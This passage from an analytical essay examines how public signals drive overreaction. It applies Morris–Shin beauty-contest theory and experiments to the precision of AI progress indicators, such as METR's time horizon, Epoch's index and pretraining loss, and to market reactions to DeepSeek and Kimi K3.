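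### Double overreaction

Using information also takes attention, even when the information is free. In *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) modelled actors who divide one unit of attention between two sources. Each source may contain an error that all its readers share. Readers also add their own errors, which are larger when they give the source less attention.

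In the experimental version, one source resembles a public announcement. Its shared error has a variance of 2, but anyone who gives it full attention reads it without personal error. The other source has no shared error, but even readers who give it full attention make a personal error with a variance of 1. The second source is better for a person who only wants to know the fundamental. A person who wants to match others minds a shared error less, because everyone makes it together. With r = 0.85, the shared error counts for only 15% of its variance, or 0.3, so the announcement becomes the better source.

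The wish to match therefore raises the announcement's weight in two ways. Without that wish, people should ignore the announcement when dividing their attention and give it a weight of 0.25. With r = 0.85 and attention unchanged, the weight rises to 0.43, which is the overreaction that Morris and Shin described. When people also shift their attention to the announcement, they read it more accurately and the other source less accurately, and the weight reaches 0.87. More than two thirds of the total increase depends on this shift in attention.

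The experiment in Strasbourg had 144 participants in groups of six. Some groups played the game both with and without a motive to match each other. Others played the matching game and a version in which everyone received fixed signals and did not have to divide their attention.

| Game | Attention to the announcement: predicted | Observed | Weight on the announcement: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
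| No wish to match, attention free | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| r = 0.85, attention free | 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| r = 0.85, fixed signals | – | – | 0.87 | 0.68 |

In all twelve groups that played both with and without an incentive to match, attention and weight were both higher with the incentive. This supports the double overreaction, but the effects were less than half as large as the theory predicts. On average, attention rose by 0.43 instead of the predicted 1, and weight rose by 0.27 instead of 0.62.

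Because participants also reported their expectations, Baeriswyl and colleagues could identify what caused the shortfall in the matching game. Participants paid too little attention to the announcement, which lowered its weight by about 10 percentage points. They also underestimated how strongly others would rely on it, which lowered the weight by a further 14 points and fits the misjudged beliefs in Cornand and Heinemann's experiment. Their actions were consistent with their expectations. Payoffs hardly changed near the equilibrium, so participants had little incentive to get these choices exactly right, which may explain why they learned little over 15 rounds.

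Baeriswyl and colleagues conclude that, for central banks, influencing who pays attention to an announcement matters as much as choosing its content. A published figure isn't common knowledge if half its audience hasn't read it. Similarly, a benchmark result on a newspaper's front page may have more effect than an equally informative result in a technical report.

### Publicity without new content

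Students who play for a few euros may behave differently from investors with millions at stake. Studying investors is harder, because an announcement usually brings new facts and wide publicity at the same time. Cornand and Heinemann mention one test on financial markets, in which Ehrmann and Fratzscher examined reactions to statements by members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee and argued that imprecise public information made the committee's later decisions harder to predict. Separating the effect of publicity from that of content still requires a case in which information became more public but no more informative.

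The shares of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, came close to providing one. On a Sunday in May 1998, the *New York Times* described two of its experimental drugs, which had shrunk large tumours in mice by cutting off the tumours' blood supply. The shares had traded at about $12 the previous Friday. On Monday they reached $85 and closed at $51.81, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*.

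The findings were more than five months old. *Nature* had published them the previous November, when several newspapers, including the *New York Times*, also covered them. EntreMed's shares had risen 28% then, to $15.25, but had since lost nearly all of the gain. The company's finance chief told the *Los Angeles Times* that the article had made more people aware of the research and that no new scientific findings were behind the jump. The shares kept closing above $30 over the next three weeks, and other biotechnology shares rose as well.

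The episode shows how strongly investors can respond to publicity, but it has several possible explanations. Some buyers had never heard of the drugs, so the article was news to them. Others may have read its prominence as a sign that experts now took the drugs more seriously, or may have got carried away, as one analyst quoted at the time believed. Others may have known about the November results and bought because they expected the article's readers to buy. Only this last group behaved like the players in a beauty contest, and we cannot tell from the share price how large it was.

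A change in Argentina's bank lending rules gives cleaner evidence. If one lender to a company close to distress cuts its credit, the company becomes less able to repay its other lenders, so they want to cut theirs too. A reform announced in April 1998 forced lenders to share negative assessments of their borrowers that they had previously kept to themselves. The sharing began in July.

Liberti, Herzberg and Paravisini found in *Public information and coordination* that banks with a poor opinion of a borrower reduced their lending when that opinion became public. The banks had learned nothing new about the borrower, but they anticipated how other lenders would react to the bad news. An earlier draft, which Cornand and Heinemann summarize, reported that publicity led to more defaults, permanently lower debt and borrowing from fewer lenders.

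These banks were professionals lending real money, so ignorance or excitement cannot easily explain their response. Their response is the best field evidence here that publicity can change behaviour through what people expect of one another. It does not establish that the banks gave the information too much weight, because their fear was partly justified. A company that loses its other lenders is a worse risk, so the banks' actions changed the fundamental, which cannot happen in Morris and Shin's model. By analogy, an investor with doubts about an AI company might keep its shares while those doubts were private, but sell on learning that a newspaper was about to publish them.

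## How accurate the best-known AI progress indicators are

How much weight an AI indicator deserves depends on its precision, which readers usually have to guess. Evaluators publish confidence intervals for some indicators, but these cover only chance variation in the measurement, such as which tasks happened to be in the test. They don't cover the error that arises when an indicator measures something other than the pace of AI progress. In Morris and Shin's model, the precision of a public signal has to account for both kinds of error, so an indicator is less precise than its confidence interval suggests.

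The harm a published indicator can do also depends on whether developers' private evidence contains the same error, as Morris, Shin and Tong pointed out. Developers keep most of this evidence secret, so outsiders have to judge how much error the two share from how developers and the indicator's publishers build their tests.

### METR's time horizon

METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said the chart introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which is how long humans typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

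METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks and then has the model attempt them. It fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k],

where t is the human time for a task and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because a task with t = h gives a chance of one half.

METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by redrawing the set of tasks at random many times and recalculating the estimate each time. In a note for METR on the method's limits, one of the method's main developers wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Intervals used to run from about half to about twice the estimate, but they widened as models began to solve most of the tasks.

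The top of the Opus 4.5 interval is about eleven times the bottom. That range covers slightly more than a year of progress if horizons grow tenfold a year, or two years at the older estimate of one doubling every seven months.

METR's time horizon chart is a better guide to how fast AI is advancing than to what any one model can do. A set of tasks that makes one model look better than it is tends to do the same for the others, so part of the error cancels when we compare them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend without METR's assumption that we know exactly how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised individual models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people shifted them by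 a factor of 2.3.

The growth rate still depends on which tasks METR uses and how long it thinks they take people. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* reported that estimated progress became a lot faster. METR has only guesses for how long most of the longer tasks take people. Cunningham, a METR researcher, warned that a consistent mistake in these guesses would distort the measured acceleration of 2025. The doubling time could also change if METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

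Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons may not be equally difficult for AI systems to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take half an hour, but it rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

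Many readers also mistake the horizon for the time an AI can work alone. According to METR's note, it is the amount of human work an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. The original tasks came mostly from software and research, and horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen and operating it. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, but the original paper had only about 170 tasks in all.

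Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart's implications with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons Naam inferred from capability scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from the inference, since METR had not measured those horizons directly. The method is also weak at estimating the 80% horizon, because its curve has only two parameters and better results on very long tasks can lower the estimate. But a factor of more than 30 is too large to explain by sampling error, and it suggests that the test tasks are much tidier than real work.

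Developers' private evidence probably contains part of this error. If a computer can grade a task, a developer can train its models on similar tasks by rewarding success. METR concedes in its note that this makes it hard to write gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance. This weakness also affects a developer's own automatic tests, but not its observations of how its staff use the models.

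METR has begun to test messier work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's November 2026 update includes such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are harder to turn into a single number, but errors in them are less likely to match those in a developer's automatic tests.

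### Epoch's capability index

A benchmark is informative only for a while. Early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%, so no single benchmark can track progress over many years. The research group Epoch AI joins many of them together with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers at the same time. For each model and benchmark, it assumes that

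score = 1 / [1 + e^(−s(C − D))],

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If s is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. With enough overlapping results, Epoch can search for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores. Two models can then have comparable numbers even if they never took the same test.

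The zero point and unit size of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. GPT-5 first scored 2.7 and now scores 150 only because Epoch changed the scale. So a score of 150 does not mean a model is 15% better than one that scores 130.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Before the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index. At that pace, the interval covers about half a year of progress. That is narrower than the interval for the time horizon, but still too wide to show which of two rival models is better when their scores differ by one point.

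Epoch has also used the index to test whether AI progress is speeding up. It found that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four data series and checked which best predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the series: the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves did almost as well on any single series, so the paper could not determine the growth rate precisely.

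The fourth series, from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three series that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch concludes that the speed-up may be less general than its headline numbers suggest.

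Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI has no scale on which each extra point always stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, one cannot say that AI is accelerating. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better.

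The index has the same problem. Its units come from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Epoch chose by convention, and other curves can also fit the scores. Lewis considers this choice minor on its own because it would leave the broad trend intact. The bigger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. AI progress could slow while new benchmarks measured ever finer differences. The index could distinguish this from steady progress only if scores on every benchmark followed a curve of exactly the same shape, which they do not.

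Lewis also thinks the index and the time horizon measure nearly the same thing on different scales. The horizon grows roughly like ten raised to the power of a model's total score on METR's tasks. If hours of human time were the right unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier AI progress combined, but progress looks fairly steady when measured by total score.

This objection leaves rankings mostly intact but does much more damage to claims such as "twice as fast", which are the ones that reach the headlines. It also means that the 2024 acceleration in both measures may come from the same artefact. If so, an investor who treats the two charts as independent confirmation would give them too much weight, even without wanting to match other investors.

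Anthropic's private index overlaps with the public one. According to the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company's version combines internal and external benchmarks on one scale. An error in the public benchmarks therefore also affects the private index, though the internal tests may dilute it.

### A single reading above the trend

A reader's impression of the pace of progress can depend on which result they see, as two of Anthropic's models show. The company fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the slope of 13.6 points a year mentioned above. Claude Mythos Preview, from a new and larger family of models, scored 5.8 points above the line, as if it had arrived five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

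Someone who saw only the Mythos result could have become alarmed. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would happen if time horizons now doubled every month. Seven more doublings in 2026 would raise them from 87 hours to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The post called this scenario unlikely but not impossible.

Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence about the frontier, because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview. The score fits an unchanged trend, so it could have made a reader complacent. Its position on the trend line does suggest that Mythos Preview had not yet done much to speed up the development of Anthropic's other models.

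Later data fall between the two extremes. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Mythos Preview was therefore part of a real acceleration, but a smaller one than the fourfold acceleration implied by eight months of progress in two months. METR considered whether a single jump could explain the data and rejected the idea. The forum user dprkay (2026) replied in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the graph quite well.

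A reader in the spring would have done best to move their forecast part of the way towards the Mythos reading, as the Bayesian formula implies for any noisy signal. Headlines make this harder because they report records, which are more likely than ordinary results to be too high. Someone who hears only about records will therefore tend to overestimate the pace of progress.

### Training compute

For years, outsiders had to estimate how much computation went into leading models because developers kept the figures secret. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) pointed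 out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training.

Unlike the errors in Morris and Shin's model, errors of this kind do not average out to zero. If most published estimates are too high, collecting more of them does not help. Overestimates of the computation a model used could also make people complacent about the pace of AI. Someone who believes them will underestimate how much algorithms have improved, and may then expect progress to slow when data centres become scarce. McCandlish similarly argued that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, so capabilities could keep accelerating without much larger training runs.

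It could also exempt models that the law should cover. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead, while admitting that the lower threshold would probably affect it more than most of its competitors. The commenter backslashN feared that the disclosure undermines plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more compute.

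A developer knows its own compute exactly, so errors in public estimates do not affect its private information about it. But it has to guess its rivals' compute like everybody else. If it overestimates theirs, it may conclude that it can keep up only by building larger clusters, when better algorithms would be enough.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has an exact definition. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The loss is the average, over the whole text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In Raschka's example, "I really like chocolate", the last of these is the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after reading the first three words.

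Reversing the logarithm turns a loss back into a typical probability for the correct token. The values below come from Pachocki's post as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the probabilities follow from them:

| OpenAI model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
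| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences in loss look small, and they do not indicate in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but does not measure it in equal steps.

Cotra and Denain reported a sevenfold acceleration based on two straight lines drawn through the results of 13 models. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, which starts in February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and that METR gives a range of roughly four to ten.

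Part of the multiple may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code, and OpenAI admits the sample is small. The newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were. The long flat stretch before 2026 would then be partly due to the missing correction, as would some of the contrast with what followed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though the newsletter doubts it.

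Under the commenter gw's catching-up explanation, the measurement is accurate. gw cited OpenAI's president, who had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date coincides with the bend in METR's plot. If this explanation is right, the slope after February reflects both a backlog of earlier research and new progress, and a forecaster who extends it into 2027 would be too alarmed.

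Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend matching the one in the loss. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models also differ in how well they use long outputs to reason toward an answer, and improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. On their hypothesis, OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better reasoning in different proportions over time. If they are right, neither indicator is wrong, but a government that watched only the loss would see a sharp break in early 2026 that does not appear in either index.

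Kaplan praised the loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but listed three drawbacks of using it to set limits on development. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

- The loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning.
- A developer can shift the number through the way it sets up training or formats the test.
- A cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

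Anthropic's models illustrate the first drawback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 versus 0.902), but also a lower score on the index (137 versus 149).

The second drawback matters most once a figure becomes a target. OpenAI had little reason to make its reported loss look better when nothing depended on it, so the historical curve is probably more trustworthy than figures reported under an agreement to limit loss would be. The third drawback concerns the effects of such a limit, not the accuracy of the signal.

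Kaplan's release of Anthropic's curve gave outsiders a second series, but each company measures the loss on its own code, so readers can compare only the slopes. METR's researchers thought that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic's had already been falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This is some evidence that the sevenfold figure describes OpenAI's history more than the state of the whole field.

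Another developer's private loss curve would also fail to reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. But the developer also knows how its finished models perform, so the loss alone is unlikely to mislead it. Investors and officials who follow one chart are more likely to be misled.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic was based on better access than any of these indicators. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

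METR's estimate that the pace has roughly doubled uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. It is based mainly on Anthropic's capability scores, which had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Within four days of publication, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeated this wider range but called it a confidence interval, although it was a rough judgement and not a statistical result.

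METR offered two explanations for why its figure for all developers combined was lower, at 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread opened in 2024), suggested a third. When Epoch's frontier scores sped up in 2024, the change came from OpenAI, whose models started to improve about twice as fast with the arrival of reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, but a similar one in late 2025. Each company may therefore have had the same one-off speed-up at different dates. In that case Anthropic's recent pace owes less to AI doing research than METR believes, and there is less reason to expect a further doubling.

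METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It accepts that other factors probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025. Readers who agree on the factor of two can therefore have very different expectations for 2027.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the redacted report, and even the full evidence might not be enough. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access similar to what its own risk teams have. This would at least show whether others interpret the same evidence differently.

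METR's estimate rests on the same internal data as Anthropic's own, so it does not give the company independent evidence. Any error in those data would affect both the public and the private signal. Anthropic should therefore revise its view less than a rival would after reading the same report, even though the rival has more reason to wonder what was redacted.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

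Anthropic's statements about its own pace were less exact than the evidence behind them. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

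The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97. A reader who took it to mean 1.2 would have been complacent because of the wording rather than noise in the data.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This criticism was milder than in the spring, when METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Private evidence can be imprecise too, and a developer that trusted such a survey over a good public indicator would be giving the public indicator too little weight.

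Anthropic said in its securities filing that it might imminently meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but not that it had done so. Even a definite announcement would contain less information than the estimates behind it. The threshold is twice the earlier pace, which is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, although METR measured from a different baseline. Whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold may therefore depend on which models it includes or how it fits the trend. A news report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold could still give the impression of a sudden change.

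The policy also requires AI to be the plausible cause. If 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, as METR guesses, an overall multiple of 1.9 includes an AI speed-up of about 1.7. AI doesn't have to double the pace alone, so the company could meet the condition with an AI contribution of this size if the overall multiple rose slightly. Someone who read the announcement as "AI has doubled the speed of research" would then overestimate AI's contribution.

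## How markets and commentators responded to headline AI news

Share prices offer a rough check on whether investors give headline AI news too much weight. If they do, prices would move more than the news warrants and later reverse. Prices could also respond to publicity about something already known, as may have happened with EntreMed's shares in 1998. A large move alone does not show that investors overreacted, because important news should move prices a lot.

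### What a reversal can show

For investors in chipmakers, the fundamental is how many chips AI companies will buy. That depends on the pace of AI progress and on how much computation the progress takes.

Suppose these investors hear of a cheaper way to train AI models. They see a one in four chance that it will wipe out 68% of a chipmaker's value, and otherwise expect no effect. The shares should fall by 17%, then recover fully if the danger passes. This crash and recovery could happen without anybody making a mistake.

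One reversal proves little. If prices always reflected everything investors knew, price moves after announcements would on average neither reverse nor continue. Regular reversals across many announcements would mean that the announcements had pushed prices too far.

Even a full price reversal would not show that investors' wish to match one another had made their shared error larger. The error reverses in full when the truth comes out, with or without that wish, and only the size of the reversal differs. Researchers cannot tell how large it would otherwise have been, because they cannot infer investors' private beliefs from prices.

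Share prices can also recover for reasons unrelated to the news that lowered them. AI shares fell in September 2026 after industry leaders called for slower development, then rose again a week later. *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the rise to excitement about a new Meta product.

The publicity test also has a weakness, because popularity can itself be new information. If an AI app becomes the most downloaded in the country, investors learn something about demand for it, even if its technical details have been available for weeks.

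### DeepSeek's training cost

On December 26, 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that anyone could download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put its training cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" (trial runs that test one design choice at a time).

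Specialists saw at once that the number was remarkable. On the day of the release, Willison (2024) compared the new model with Meta's Llama 3 405B, which had taken eleven times as many chip hours to train (30.8 million) and looked weaker.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called it deceptive to price a model by its final training run. Its guess was that preliminary experiments had taken two to four times as much computation as the final run, which would add $11–22 million at the same hourly price. It put DeepSeek's total costs for a year closer to $500 million.

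An investor forecasting chip sales needed to know how many chips a company must have to build a model like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's final training run used 2,048 chips, but outside estimates quoted by Interconnects put its whole stock at the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

Comparisons in dollars exaggerated DeepSeek's advantage further. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares DeepSeek's $5.576 million with an estimated $170 million for Meta's model, about 30 times as much. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip hour, Meta's chip hours would have cost about $62 million, so much of the gap comes from different accounting.

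### A week's delay

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific problems, and DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. R1's performance and price were new information, but the $5.576 million training cost had been public for almost four weeks and was for V3, the base model. The cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, about $294,000, became public only in September.

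Nvidia's shares hardly reacted that week. According to Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, people who had tried DeepSeek's model agreed by Wednesday, January 22, that it was as good as the company said. That day the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal publicly asked whether the model should change how investors value AI companies and their suppliers. Experts on social media were already arguing about how much DeepSeek had really spent. Yet AI shares surged that Wednesday after President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, according to The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025).

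Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% on Monday, January 27, from $142.62 to $118.42. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company. The Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 3.0%. Some power companies that expected to supply data centres fell even further, including Vistra, which lost 28.3%.

If no relevant news arrived over the weekend, Friday's and Monday's prices could not both have been right. Either investors had been complacent about a threat to chip demand for a week, or they overreacted on Monday. DeepSeek's app did overtake ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart by Monday, but a chatbot's popularity is weak evidence about how many chips training requires.

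Attention changed much more than the evidence did. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, a 2026 study, notes that machine-learning specialists took an interest immediately, while the wider public's attention peaked a week after the release. Surface Area reports that by Sunday many people on social media expected Nvidia's shares to plunge on Monday morning.

The episode most resembled a beauty contest that Sunday. An investor who had read V3's technical report in December and found no threat to Nvidia still had a reason to sell, because others were about to. But the newsletter's impression of social media is weak evidence, and nobody has shown how many of Monday's sellers sold for that reason. Others may have sold because they had just heard of DeepSeek for the first time.

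Investors did not sell everything connected with AI. Meta, which buys chips and gives its own models away, rose 1.9%. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure, and more if they were short of money. These gains make sense if cheap AI hurts suppliers of computing power and helps companies that use AI. They are evidence against blind panic, but investors could still have reasoned consistently from a mistaken cost figure.

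### How much of the DeepSeek fall reversed

Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% the next day, recovering about 44% of the loss. Nukta (2025) attributed the rise to investors looking for bargains. On February 18, three weeks after the fall, the shares traded above $143, higher than just before the fall, according to The Japan Times (2025).

The first day's recovery is better evidence of an overreaction than the later recovery, because little had changed since Monday. By mid-February investors had learned that the big technology companies were not cutting their spending plans, so some of the later recovery was a reasonable response to new facts, as in the example of the chipmaker whose danger passes.

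Whether the January fall looks like an overreaction also depends on the date chosen for comparison. By April 7 the shares had fallen to $86.62, according to Fast Company (2025), five days after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world. Anyone who compared only January and April prices could have concluded that the January fall was too small. In late June the shares closed at a record $154.31.

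Chip demand, a more direct test than share prices, did not fall. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $44 billion in revenue between February and April 2025, and $82 billion over the same three months of 2026. Weekly use of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading American developers' share of this traffic dropped from 64% to 23%, but use of their closed models still grew almost fortyfold.

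Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use may increase total consumption of it. If so, investors could have made two separate mistakes. Some took the $5.576 million cost of one training run for the cost of building a frontier model. Others may have understood DeepSeek's efficiency correctly but wrongly concluded that the world would need fewer chips. Better reporting of the training cost would have prevented only the first mistake.

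Commentators disagreed from the start. Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management said DeepSeek could reduce demand for chips if it proved to be a better product. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust thought investors had overreacted, because DeepSeek's models competed with chatbots, and data centres would still need Nvidia. Investors were betting on less spending, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", which suggests a race that demands more effort.

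A year later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of a "massive overreaction". Insurance Journal (2026) supported this view by citing Nvidia's 58% gain since the selloff and the roughly $475 billion that four technology companies expected to invest in 2026. If the 58% is measured from Monday's closing price, the gain from the price before the fall is about 31%. Hassabis runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and both judgements were made with hindsight. The fears did not come true, but that does not show that a 17% fall was unreasonable in January 2025.

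Investors' misreading of the $5.576 million figure and their late attention to it best explain the fall. The figure was already public, with its limits stated beside it, and specialists had corrected the common misreading before R1 appeared. The quick partial rebound fits this explanation, but it also fits investors giving public information too much weight. The expectation that others would sell probably made the fall larger, but there is no way to tell by how much.

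### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Taboga compares the two episodes using price changes over a few days:

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
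| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

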